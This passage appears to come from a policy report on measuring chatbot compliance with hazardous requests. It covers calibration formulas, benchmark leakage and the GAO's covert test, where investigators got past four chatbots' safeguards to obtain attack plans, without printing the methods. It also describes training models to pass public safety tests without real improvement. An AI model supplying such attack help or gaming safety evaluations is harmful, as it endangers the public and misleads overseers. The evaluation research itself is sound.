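The partnership also depends on relations between the company and the government, which broke down in 2026. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The dispute was about military uses of Claude, not nuclear testing. But an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem,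 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, in August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the broader federal restrictions, but in September an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep excluding the company. NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's exclusion doesn't directly cover it. Neither ruling shows whether NNSA's specialists kept testing Claude.

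Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA because it already has the indicators. Updating the classifier would be harder, because new models may give kinds of help that the specialists never saw from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic would need people with clearances to work out which indicators to add.

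## Using restricted tests to calibrate public benchmarks

Calibration means measuring how scores on sanitized requests relate to scores on real ones, so that people can correct or interpret the sanitized scores. Comparing the nuclear classifier's scores on synthetic prompts with its scores on the specialists' own questions would have been one example. Only someone with access to the real requests can do the measuring, but anyone could use the result.

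Testers can calibrate a public benchmark across items or across models. To calibrate across items, they give one model many real requests and their sanitized versions and measure how much its compliance rate changes. They can then use the difference to correct the rate measured on sanitized requests. To calibrate across models, they test many models on a public set and a restricted set, and check whether the models that comply most on one also comply most on the other. This shows whether readers can trust a public ranking, which is often what they want to know.

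### Correcting a compliance rate

Paired items are a real request and its sanitized version, matched in everything except the hazardous content. Suppose an institute has 200 pairs. It puts both versions to the same model in separate conversations, with the same safeguards switched on. The model also answers a public set of 1,000 other sanitized requests, written in the same way. The corrected compliance rate is then

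corrected rate = *P* + (*R* − *S*)

where *P* is the rate on the large public set, *R* is the rate on the 200 real requests, and *S* is the rate on their 200 sanitized versions. The difference *R* − *S* estimates how much sanitizing changes compliance, and adding it to *P* undoes the change.

The table uses invented numbers for two models. They have the same compliance rates, including 4% on the public set, but differ in how often they treat the two versions of a request alike.

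| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with both versions | 4 pairs | 8 pairs |
| Complies with the real version only | 14 | 10 |
| Complies with the sanitized version only | 4 | 0 |
| Complies with neither | 178 | 182 |
| Rate on real requests (*R*) | 9% | 9% |
| Rate on their sanitized versions (*S*) | 4% | 4% |
| Corrected rate, with 95% margin | 9% ± 4.3 points | 9% ± 3.3 points |
| Rate from the 200 real requests alone | 9% ± 4.0 points | 9% ± 4.0 points |

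For both models, the public benchmark gives a rate of 4%, while the rate on real requests is about 9%. The correction removes this bias. The corrected rate equals *R* here only because *P* and *S* are equal. If the public benchmark had given 5%, the corrected rate would have been 10%.

The margins come from the pairs in which the model treats the two versions differently. Score each pair +1 if the model complies only with the real version, −1 if it complies only with the sanitized one, and 0 otherwise. For model A the average score is 10/200, or 0.05, and the variance is 18/200 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The margin is

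1.96 × √(0.0875/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/1000) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. Using only the real requests gives 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91/200), or 4.0 points. The 1,000 extra requests have made the estimate slightly less precise, and a million more would not rescue it, because the margin would still be 4.1 points from the pairs alone.

The correction works better for model B because, in the 200 pairs, model B answers the real version of every request whose sanitized version it answers. For model B, the pairs and the public set together give as much precision as about 297 real requests alone, compared with about 172 for model A. The correction removes bias in any case, but it adds precision only when a model responds similarly to both versions of a request. At these compliance rates, the model must answer the real versions of at least six of the eight requests whose sanitized versions it answers.

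Some of the disagreement within pairs may be chance, because models vary their replies. A model that complies half the time with either version of a request will treat the two versions differently in half of all single trials, even though sanitizing had no effect on its compliance rate. Asking each version ten times and averaging would remove much of this noise. Expert time for writing and grading is scarce. Repeating requests takes no extra writing, but someone with clearance may still have to grade the replies.

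In the example, an institute that has put 200 real requests to a model already knows the answer, 9% give or take 4 points, and could simply publish it. The correction becomes useful when no real requests were available for the model behind a public score, which might be next month's version or a competitor's model. Using it that way depends on assumptions that can't be checked with arithmetic.

### Where the formula comes from

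Survey statisticians have used the same idea, called double sampling, for decades. They measure many units with a quick method, then measure some of them again with a slower, more accurate one to estimate the quick method's error. For example, a forester might judge the timber in 1,000 trees by eye, then fell and measure 50 of them. If the eye estimates for those 50 are on average 10% too low, the forester raises the estimate for all 1,000 trees to correct for it.

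In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general method for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and a few trustworthy measurements. To estimate an average, they take the mean prediction over the large set and subtract the predictions' mean error on the small set. They acknowledge that this is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. In a calibration of compliance rates, the model's response to the sanitized request serves as the prediction, and its response to the real request serves as the measurement.

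Poor predictions widen the method's interval but don't bias its estimate, so an institute can use sanitized requests without first showing that they are faithful. Researchers already evaluate language models this way. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists combining a few human ratings with many machine-generated ones among the method's typical uses. In that case, the human and machine ratings are of the same reply. A compliance calibration would compare replies to two different requests. The formula allows this, but the agreement is likely to be much weaker.

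*PPI++* (2023), a later refinement, uses the data to choose a weight, λ, for the public set, so that the estimate becomes *R* + λ(*P* − *S*). A λ of 1 gives the full correction, and a λ of 0 ignores the public set. The best value depends on how closely the paired responses vary together. It is about 0.36 for model A, where the margin falls from 4.3 to 3.8 points, and about 0.79 for model B, where it falls only from 3.3 to 3.2. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

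In practice, testers have to estimate λ from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the tuned method can then do worse than the trustworthy measurements alone. For normally distributed data, it does better only if the correlation between the cheap and trustworthy measurements exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of pairs. This threshold is about 0.07 for 200 pairs and 0.24 for 20, but it is only a rough guide here because compliance data are yes-or-no and mostly no. Model A's correlation of about 0.29 is well above 0.07, but it depends on just four pairs in which the model answered both versions. Mani and colleagues also warn that using the same data to choose λ and calculate the margin tends to make the margin look too small. They recommend splitting the data, but a set of 200 pairs with 18 positive results is hardly large enough to split.

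An institute can calculate how many trustworthy measurements a study needs before asking its experts to write anything. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this, based on how many easily obtained measurements the study has. If the easily obtained measurements are uninformative, the formulas reduce to the ordinary sample-size calculation. Assuming they are uninformative is safe for a first study, since nobody outside the institutes knows how well paired responses agree.

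### Which requests belong in the pairs

In its basic form, the method assumes that the small and large sets are samples from one population. A forester can easily meet this assumption by picking 50 of the 1,000 trees at random, but it is harder to meet for weapons requests.

Testers could start with real requests and write a sanitized version of each. The real requests would resemble what the experts think an attacker would ask, but the sanitized versions may not resemble any existing public benchmark. A correction calculated from these pairs applies to a new public set written by the same people in the same way, but applying it to an existing benchmark such as HarmBench would be a guess.

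Testers could instead take a random sample of items from a benchmark people already use and have experts restore the hazard to each. This would calibrate that benchmark, but it would estimate compliance with the dangerous originals of its items, which will be unrealistic if the benchmark's writers chose unrealistic subjects. Some items may have no original because their writers invented the substance.

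Comparing compliance rates is a partial check on whether the sets match. If the model complies with 4% of the sanitized requests in the pairs but 12% of the public set, the sets evidently differ, and evaluators should find out why before applying the correction. Similar rates, as in the example, are reassuring but don't prove that the requests are alike.

Existing benchmarks may also be too small to serve as the large public set. HarmBench has 56 items on chemical or biological harm. A compliance rate of 4% on 56 items has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the margin from the 200 real requests, and the public set is meant to reduce that margin.

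### Whether a public ranking holds

An institute could calibrate across models without pairs by testing several models on its restricted set and comparing the results with their public scores. The usual statistic is the correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of rates rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

With only five models, a correlation of 0.8 between public and restricted scores has a 95% interval from about −0.28 to 0.99. The two sets of scores could agree almost perfectly, or the public ranking could be slightly backwards. With 20 models, the interval narrows to between 0.55 and 0.92. AISI's trends report drew on more than 30 systems, which would be enough if they had all been tested on the same requests. Models from one developer tend to share training data and filters, so 20 models from four companies are less informative than 20 unrelated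 ones.

A perfect correlation between public and restricted compliance rates would not show that the two rates are equal. If each model complied with exactly 20 percentage points more of the restricted requests than of the public ones, the correlation would be 1, but every public rate would underestimate compliance with restricted requests by 20 points.

A high correlation can also arise when the two tests measure different things. Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models from four developers, and the routine tasks ranked them in almost the same order as the tasks with concealed hazards, presumably because some models refuse more of everything. Similarly, *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that, across harmful prompts in general, models that refused more of them also refused more benign questions, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A public benchmark could therefore correlate well with a restricted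 test by measuring general caution. Such a benchmark would help distinguish a cautious model from a permissive one, but it would not help in choosing between two equally cautious models when only one recognizes a dangerous synthesis.

Public safety tests also disagree with one another. SSP-Bench compared existing refusal tests with its own automatically generated prompts. The correlation across models was −0.06 for one test, 0.68 for another, and 0.73 for the average of the refusal tests. All of these prompts are substitutes for real hazardous requests, so the comparison can't show which test best predicts how models respond to real ones. It suggests that a calibration of one public benchmark won't carry over to another, and that an average of several may be a better candidate for calibration than any single test.

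*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides a more worrying example, from restricted biology prompts. It tested 52 models on 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gives access to them only on request. Many of the benign prompts ask for general or widely known information about risky subjects, and making a hazardous request more general produces roughly the same kind of prompt.

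The benign prompts set the most cautious models apart but hardly distinguished the rest. Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models answered between 76% and 89% of them, while most other models answered at least 98%. GPT-5 complied with about 27% of the restricted prompts and Mistral's models with about 90%, yet all of them answered at least 98% of the benign ones. (Marshall and colleagues use "compliance" for correct refusal of the restricted prompts, so the rates given here for those prompts are 100% minus their figures.) A public benchmark made of heavily generalized requests could also hide large differences between models. The benign prompts were not sanitized versions of the restricted ones, so this is only an analogy and can't be used to calibrate such a benchmark.

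### The nearest thing to a published calibration

No government institute appears to have published a calibration of compliance rates in the research literature, though one may exist in an unpublished file or a little-noticed report. AISI's comparisons of HarmBench with its private questions are similar in form, but nobody matched the questions, and the comparison with published numbers for both sets didn't cover CBRN.

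The closest published example comes from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. While writing it, the developers removed 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive to release. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes how they used those questions as a private test. They gave both the public and private sets to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets, both before and after the procedure, and the developers concluded that the public set was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

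This design is sensible and took little extra work because the dangerous questions already existed, but the evidence is thin. After the procedure, the two models scored 29% and 31% on the public biology questions. Guessing would give 25%, so similar scores on the private set are unsurprising. Before the procedure, they scored 66% and 76%. A private score around 70% on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the two sets could still differ moderately.

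The result also cannot be extended to compliance. There is no strong reason to expect a model's accuracy to drop on the withheld questions just because they are sensitive, but safeguards are designed to make it respond differently to sensitive requests. Developers still use the public questions as a stand-in. *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the chemistry part a standardized proxy for hazardous knowledge and interprets it alongside separate tests of refusal, which is the right way to use it.

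### Four assumptions

The case for calibrating public benchmarks with restricted tests rests on four assumptions:

1. The restricted requests represent what attackers would ask.
2. The two versions in each pair differ only in hazard.
3. The relationship between real and sanitized scores holds for models and dates that nobody tested.
4. Publishing the correction neither reveals hazardous information nor leads developers to train on the public set.

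All four are doubtful to some degree, but they matter for different purposes, and a failure in one doesn't always make the correction useless.

### What attackers would ask

Nobody has a random sample of requests from people trying to build weapons. The restricted requests are what experts imagine such people would ask, and the experts may get the phrasing, subjects and level of detail wrong. A correction to public benchmarks based on these requests could therefore be precise but not apply to what those people actually ask.

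Suppose 20 of the 200 real requests concern one topic, and the model complies with 12 of those but only six of the other 180. The overall rate is still 9%. But if half of attackers' requests concerned that topic, the model would comply with about 32% of all their requests. Testing more sanitized requests would not reveal this, because the problem is the mix of topics.

In BioTIER, the four most cautious models answered few restricted prompts, but a single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of those they did answer. If the experts had left that theme out, these four models' compliance rates would have fallen by nearly half. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

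An institute can respond by claiming only that the model complies with 9% of a defined list of requests, describing the list in general terms, and giving separate rates for broad topics so that readers can weigh them differently. Developers' records of suspended accounts might also show what malicious users ask, although they cover only the users who were caught. The narrower claim is more honest, but someone must still judge what mix of requests attackers would make, and intelligence agencies may be better placed than chemists to do so.

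### Whether pairs differ only in hazard

It may be impossible to write a harmless request that strictly matches a dangerous one. Replacing a dangerous substance with a harmless one changes the request's vocabulary, and often its difficulty and apparent purpose. If the model then complies more, the tester can't tell whether this is because the hazard is gone or only because a familiar word is missing.

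Whether a model refuses a question can depend more on the question's form than on its content. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, WMDP questions in their original multiple-choice form and as open questions without the answer options. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they had refused the open version in most of eight or ten attempts. A tester who paired a real open question with a sanitized multiple-choice one would mainly measure the effect of the format. Larger models with filters may behave differently, but testers can avoid this problem by using the same format for both questions.

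A rate can be corrected even if the sanitized requests don't match the real ones perfectly. The formula adds back the whole difference in scores between real and sanitized requests, whatever caused it, provided the writers sanitized the pairs and the public set in the same way. If awkward placeholders cause half of the 5-point gap, they will also have lowered the public score, so the correction will still be right.

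How closely the paired requests match matters when someone wants to explain the gap in responses or apply it to other benchmarks. To claim that models treat hazardous chemistry more leniently than harmless chemistry, an institute has to rule out wording as the cause. It could add a third version to each pair that keeps the hazard but rewords the request. If rewording alone changes the response about as often as sanitizing does, the gap is weak evidence that hazard affects the response. A correction that reflects wording will also fail when someone sanitizes requests differently. For that reason, benchmarks such as DualChem, which leave the purpose ambiguous, would need their own pairs.

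### Models and dates nobody tested

The weakest of the four assumptions is that a correction carries over to other models and later dates. The usefulness of calibration depends on this assumption more than on anything else.

Marshall and colleagues re-ran four of their models in July 2026, some weeks after the first test, with the same prompts and grading. Only Claude Opus 4.8's compliance with restricted prompts stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 54.5% to 26.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 32.8% to 47.7% and Grok 4.20's from 19.8% to 32.0%. Gemini went from the most compliant of those three to the least. Its refusals in July came almost entirely from a filter that had blocked nothing in May, so a developer can evidently change a model's results without changing its name.

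Every re-run model's score on the benign prompts changed by about two points or less. If scores on the public benchmark's sanitized requests changed as little, a correction measured in May would have been wrong by up to 28 points in July.

Applying a correction from one model to another also looks unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 3.6% of the restricted prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 58.9%, although the same company made both. The gap between results on AISI's public and private questions also differed between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

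There is also a statistical reason to think that a correction that fits one model may not fit another. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found that a single tendency to refuse could not explain how 81 models responded to HarmBench. They fitted statistical models to most of the responses and used them to predict the rest, with a penalty for wrong predictions. The best version with one scale had a penalty of 0.322, while a version with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in longer text and copyright requests had a penalty of 0.258. Two models with the same overall score can therefore refuse different things.

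Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Among models with similar overall tendencies to refuse, a few items still got different responses depending on the developer. Most of these differences disappeared when the comparison matched models on the same kind of request. This suggests calibrating direct biology questions with other direct biology questions rather than with a correction based on an overall safety score. It doesn't show that a correction works for other requests of the same kind, because HarmBench doesn't pair real requests with sanitized versions.

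An institute could measure how well corrections carry over from one model to another by calibrating several models and comparing the corrections. Suppose the real rate exceeds the sanitized rate by 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 points in five models, an average correction of 5 points. For a sixth model with a public score of 4%, the best estimate is 9%, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 1% to 17%, even if the sixth model resembles the other five. Reporting this wide interval is still more honest than giving the public score alone. The interval would narrow if the institute tested more models and found similar gaps.

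The better reply to this objection is to repeat the measurement. Writing and checking the pairs takes the most effort, and once they exist, an institute can run them on each new version of a model and on the same version every month. It would then label each correction with a model name, a configuration and an expiry date. However, the pairs become less useful with repeated use, because every run sends them through the developer's systems.

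### Leaks and training to the test

A correction such as "plus 5 points" reveals nothing about chemistry, but the detail that makes a correction useful can also make it dangerous. An attacker might use a rate for a narrow topic, based on six requests, to find where a particular model is weak. To avoid this, Marshall and colleagues reported that one theme was a blind spot for most models but withheld its name. An institute could also withhold the names of weak topics, combine small topics, or wait to publish until the developer has fixed the weakness.

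Publishing the sanitized halves of the pairs would be riskier. Someone who saw many of them and a description of the sanitizing method might be able to reconstruct the real requests. The institute can keep both halves restricted and publish only the larger set. However, requests sanitized by the same method carry some of the same risk, so experts would have to check them too.

Training on the public benchmark is harder to prevent, and an official correction gives developers more reason to care about their scores. Suppose model A's developer trains it to refuse all 1,000 public requests without changing how it responds to real ones. The public score falls from 4% to zero, and the old correction raises that to 5%, but the true rate is still about 9%. The official result has improved by four points although the model is no safer. This can also happen unintentionally, because published benchmarks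 end up in training data.

Unpublished sanitized requests would expose this. If the model refuses every public request but complies with 4% of similar requests it has never seen, training has probably contaminated the public set. BioTIER's developers have kept back a set of prompts for this purpose, because they expect that model developers with access could train on the rest. Fresh pairs would also restore the correction, but only if the institute compares the real requests with public ones rather than unseen substitutes. Experts would have to put the hazardous content back into a new sample of public items each time.

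### What an institute would have to publish

The most useful figures an institute could release are four counts: the number of requests where the model complied with both versions, only the real one, only the sanitized one, and neither. Anyone can use these to calculate both compliance rates, the correction and its margin of error. If the institute said only that public benchmarks "understate compliance by 5 points", readers wouldn't know that model A's gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. If the institute submits each request several times, four counts no longer describe the result, so it should publish the average rates and the variance of the differences instead.

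Readers would also need to know which public set the correction applies to and how the institute chose the requests for its pairs. If it chose them because earlier models had answered them, or because they seemed interesting, the pairs don't represent the public set and the formula doesn't hold. A general description of the sanitizing method would let others write compatible requests. The topics could be as broad as "production" or "acquisition", as long as readers can see how many pairs each topic contains.

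The grading rule matters just as much, because graders disagree about the cases that decide a compliance rate. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two language models as graders. Their results had a correlation of 0.99 on how often models refused harmless requests, but only 0.36 on borderline harmful replies. Most of the disagreement concerned partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that opened with a warning. If the institute's experts grade replies to the real requests strictly and a program grades replies to the public ones loosely, the correction will include the difference between graders. The same grader should therefore score both halves of each pair and the public set, and the institute should publish its grading rules with harmless examples.

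The result also has to include the configuration and the date, like any published compliance rate. An institute that can't name the model could still publish the counts without naming it. This would give outsiders their first real evidence about the size and direction of the gap, but they couldn't use it to correct any particular model's score.

The institute can do all of this without releasing any hazardous requests. It would need to run its restricted requests and their substitutes side by side, and it may have to write the substitutes specially. It would also need to publish the results, which could embarrass a developer whose goodwill it depends on for access.

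## What secrecy costs for reproducibility

Even if an institute published all of these figures, nobody outside it could repeat the test behind them. Scientists normally catch one another's mistakes through reproducibility, the ability of other people to repeat a test and get a consistent result. Restricting a test always makes it less reproducible, and how much less depends on whether the testers withhold the prompts and answers, the names of the models, or the results.

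### Six things outsiders may be unable to do

Each column of the table shows the case where testers withhold only the item in its heading and publish the rest. "Results" means findings such as compliance rates, not the model's answers.

| What an outsider might want to do | Prompts and answers withheld | Model names withheld | Results withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | Impossible | Impossible | Possible, with nothing to compare it to |
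| Run a similar test | Possible, if the testers describe their prompts well | Only by guessing the model | Possible, with nothing to compare it to |
| Check the grading | Impossible | Little affected | Impossible |
| Find errors | Only errors in design or arithmetic | Harder | Impossible |
| Compare models | Possible, if every model got the same prompts | Impossible | Impossible |
| Follow change over time | Possible, if the testers reuse their prompts | Impossible for any particular model | Impossible |

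If an institute puts the same secret requests to every model each month and publishes the results by model name, outsiders can still see which models comply most and whether their safeguards are improving. AISI's trends report comes close to this, but it doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell whose safeguards improved.

Running a similar test is a poor substitute for rerunning the same one. Suppose an institute puts 200 secret requests to a model that always answers 13 of them, answers another 10 about half the time, and never answers the rest. The institute should find a compliance rate of about 9%. If an outsider reran the same requests, their figure would be within about 2.2 percentage points of the institute's 95% of the time. If they wrote 200 new requests of the same kind, the figures could differ by up to 5.6 points through chance alone, and by more if the topics differed.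 A result of 13% would therefore be good evidence of a problem if the outsider had used the same requests, but very weak evidence if they had written new ones.

### How GAO tested four chatbots

A test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, illustrates most of these losses. GAO released its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November 2026. The test concerned explosives and the power grid, not CBRN weapons, and GAO is not a testing institute. But its method and the companies' replies are on record, which is rare in this field.

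Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to examine malicious uses of AI. After talking to experts, GAO settled on two scenarios: killing many people with an explosive device, and damaging the economy by attacking the power grid. Usage statistics showed that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini were the most popular chatbots as of April 2026, and GAO randomly assigned two of them to each scenario.

The investigators tested the chatbots that spring without telling the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). All four refused at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common. In under 12 hours of testing, each chatbot gave them information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

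Testing covertly through ordinary accounts has an advantage, because the investigators faced the same safeguards as customers, including account monitoring. Many of CAISI's tests, by contrast, use models with reduced safeguards. But the investigators worked to get past the safeguards, so their result doesn't show how often the chatbots would comply with someone who simply asked.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had read the instructions for one device and confirmed that it would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). IBTimes UK reports that investigators modified some of the other checks for safety and did not test every instruction (*US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To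 Help Plan Terror Attacks*, 2026). GAO called the plans largely viable, but said that a real attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the chatbots supplied.

### What readers of the GAO report can't check

GAO withheld the prompts, the techniques for getting past safeguards, and the most dangerous details of the answers. It named the four chatbots but labelled their results A to D, so readers don't know which one produced which plan. IBTimes UK reports that GAO was concerned that disclosure could help others reproduce the experiments, so the secrecy was meant to prevent reproduction.

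An outsider would struggle to rerun the test even with the prompts. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. "Claude 4" and "GPT-5 series" could each refer to several models, and closely related models can behave very differently, as two Claude models did in the BioTIER test.

The results may also depend on the type of account. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it varies its moderation and that the paid US accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Someone who sent the same prompts to the same model from a free account might therefore get more refusals.

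Tests also become harder to rerun over time, even without secrecy. GAO ran the tests in spring and published in November, by which time the companies had released newer models. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). When a developer retires a model or changes its filters, nobody, including GAO, can repeat the original test exactly.

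Readers can still catch some errors by comparing the details that GAO and its staff have made public. Walsh told Cybernews that the two chatbots working on explosives were "free of hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model makes up. But IBTimes UK reports that one proposed attack date did not coincide with a scheduled event, and in GAO's table only the two explosives chatbots gave exact dates, which suggests the date came from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, a question that someone with the transcripts could settle quickly.

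GAO's claim about speed is also open to doubt. GAO says on its summary page that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours instead of "weeks or months". GAO didn't measure how long the same work takes without a chatbot, so "weeks or months" is an estimate.

### Four successes in four attempts

GAO tested each chatbot on one scenario. If the four tests were independent attempts of the same kind, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 40% to 100%. For a single chatbot, with one success in one attempt, the range is 2.5% to 100%. The tests are good evidence that a persistent user could get this kind of help in spring 2026, but they can't show how often such a user would succeed.

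Readers couldn't rank the chatbots even if GAO had revealed which was which. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing an easy scenario for one company and a hard one for another, but this could still have happened by chance. GAO tested two chatbots in each scenario, with one attempt each, so a difference between chatbots could come from the model, the scenario, or the investigators' growing experience. The missing names therefore matter less here than they would in a larger test that put the same requests to every model. Without the names, though, readers can't connect a company's response to a particular failure. For example, one company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended, but readers can't tell whether it was one of the two whose chatbots had helped with explosives.

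Politicians have already drawn firmer conclusions than the test supports. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, said a terrorist could log on and leave with a concrete plan in under 12 hours. But MeriTalk (2026) reports that the investigators assembled their plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. A terrorist without that experience might need much longer, or fail.

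### What Anthropic and OpenAI objected to

Anthropic argued that GAO could not measure uplift because it had no baseline without a chatbot. It also objected to comparing chatbots that GAO had tested on different scenarios. GAO agreed that its tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between platforms. It also saw value in a controlled comparison, but said it had not set out to measure whether chatbots make planning faster.

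The design of GAO's test, not secrecy, left Anthropic's point about uplift unanswered. GAO didn't collect evidence on uplift, so publishing every transcript would not have helped. The testers in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot did collect it, by running equivalent web searches for each prompt, and they could report a result without publishing the searches.

Only the transcripts could settle OpenAI's main objection, which was that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO referred to additional information in its account of the methodology. It also said that its purpose was to examine how someone could use commercial AI maliciously, and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

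Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. GAO wanted to know whether someone using a chatbot could end up with a workable plan. Who supplied each detail doesn't matter much for that question, but it matters a great deal for a compliance test. If the investigators supplied the dangerous details and ChatGPT only organised them, the model gave less help than the finished plan suggests. Without seeing who wrote what, outsiders can't tell whether that happened or ChatGPT supplied the details itself.

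A count of the responses adds to the confusion. According to FedScoop, Walsh said that one company had sorted the responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts roughly evenly into harmless answers, refusals, and redirections towards something less harmful. The company was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses and said that three fell short of its policies.

If so, the same exchanges could support very different compliance rates. OpenAI's count of policy failures gives just under 1% (3 of 325). Counting every answer that was neither a refusal nor a redirection gives about a third. Counting the whole exchange as one attempt gives 100%, because the investigators got what they wanted. The highest figure could be fair, since a series of harmless answers can add up to a harmful plan, but the lowest could be fair too. Choosing between them requires reading the responses, which the public can't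 see.

### OpenAI's replay on a newer model

OpenAI also ran the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, a check that no member of the public could make. It reported that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that it refused the requests that had produced the three failures.

OpenAI's comparison is useful evidence because rerunning the same requests avoids the extra uncertainty of using a similar test. But OpenAI also graded the comparison itself, and IBTimes UK notes that the GAO report contains no independent verification of it.

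The replay probably also overstates the improvement. GAO's investigators could try something else after a refusal, but a replay sends the old requests in the old order even when the newer model refuses. It shows that those requests work less well, not that an investigator with another 12 hours would fail. A fair test of the newer model would need people to start again.

Replaying a conversation is also complicated because each of GAO's requests followed the chatbot's earlier replies. A company can leave those replies in, but the new model might have refused earlier in the exchange. It can instead have the new model write its own replies, but then the next request may no longer make sense. Both methods are legitimate, but they can give different refusal rates, so a company that publishes a replay should specify which one it used.

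Developers did not all have the same opportunity to repeat the test. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO in an October letter for any further detail it could share "so that we can reproduce the results" and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. If GAO withheld details that Anthropic needed to fix a weakness, the secrecy harmed safety as well as science.

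The companies also controlled some of the investigators' evidence. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Removing dangerous text is sensible if the user is a terrorist, but testers who don't save each answer immediately may then be unable to prove what the model wrote.

### When the results are withheld too

GAO published its findings but withheld the details needed to reproduce them. The White House reportedly went further in June 2026, when officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented a new executive order. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the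 matter. They said CAISI was still testing models internally.

The same story reports that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Removing an announcement affects outsiders differently from withholding a result, because they have to know that a test took place before they can ask what it found or count the missing results.

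Publication only partly stopped in June. In July, CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, one of Kimi K3. By 8 November, the Associated Press had reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Scale AI still published the DualChem benchmark it had built with the center, and NIST released draft guidance on measuring uplift, but neither replaces the center's own evaluations of named models.

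Both July assessments covered open-weight models from Chinese companies. If the center publishes results for Chinese models but not for American ones, readers will get a distorted picture even if every published number is right. They may learn that a Chinese model complies more often than its American rivals, but not whether the newest American model complies more often than the previous one.

Unpublished results can mislead readers even when nobody withholds them for political reasons. Suppose an institute has completed 40 evaluations, 10 of which found a serious problem, and it publishes six at random. There is about a 15% chance that none of the six found a serious problem. If officials choose which six to publish, readers can't calculate how far to trust the record, because that depends on the officials' reasons.

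In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help researchers and the organisations that build benchmarks, and pointed out that CAISI had warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models through its work on DeepSeek. Budd objected to a general halt to publication, but he accepted that some research might have to stay secret and supported the NSA's role in protecting critical systems.

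The center's independence has since come into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the November report, says that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't prove that anyone has changed or suppressed a finding, but it matters more than usual because outsiders can't repeat the center's tests. Readers have to judge the results partly by whether the center was free to report bad news.

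### The classified benchmark and the missing framework

Executive Order 14409, which reportedly prompted the halt, makes secrecy part of the test's design. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are responsible for its classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

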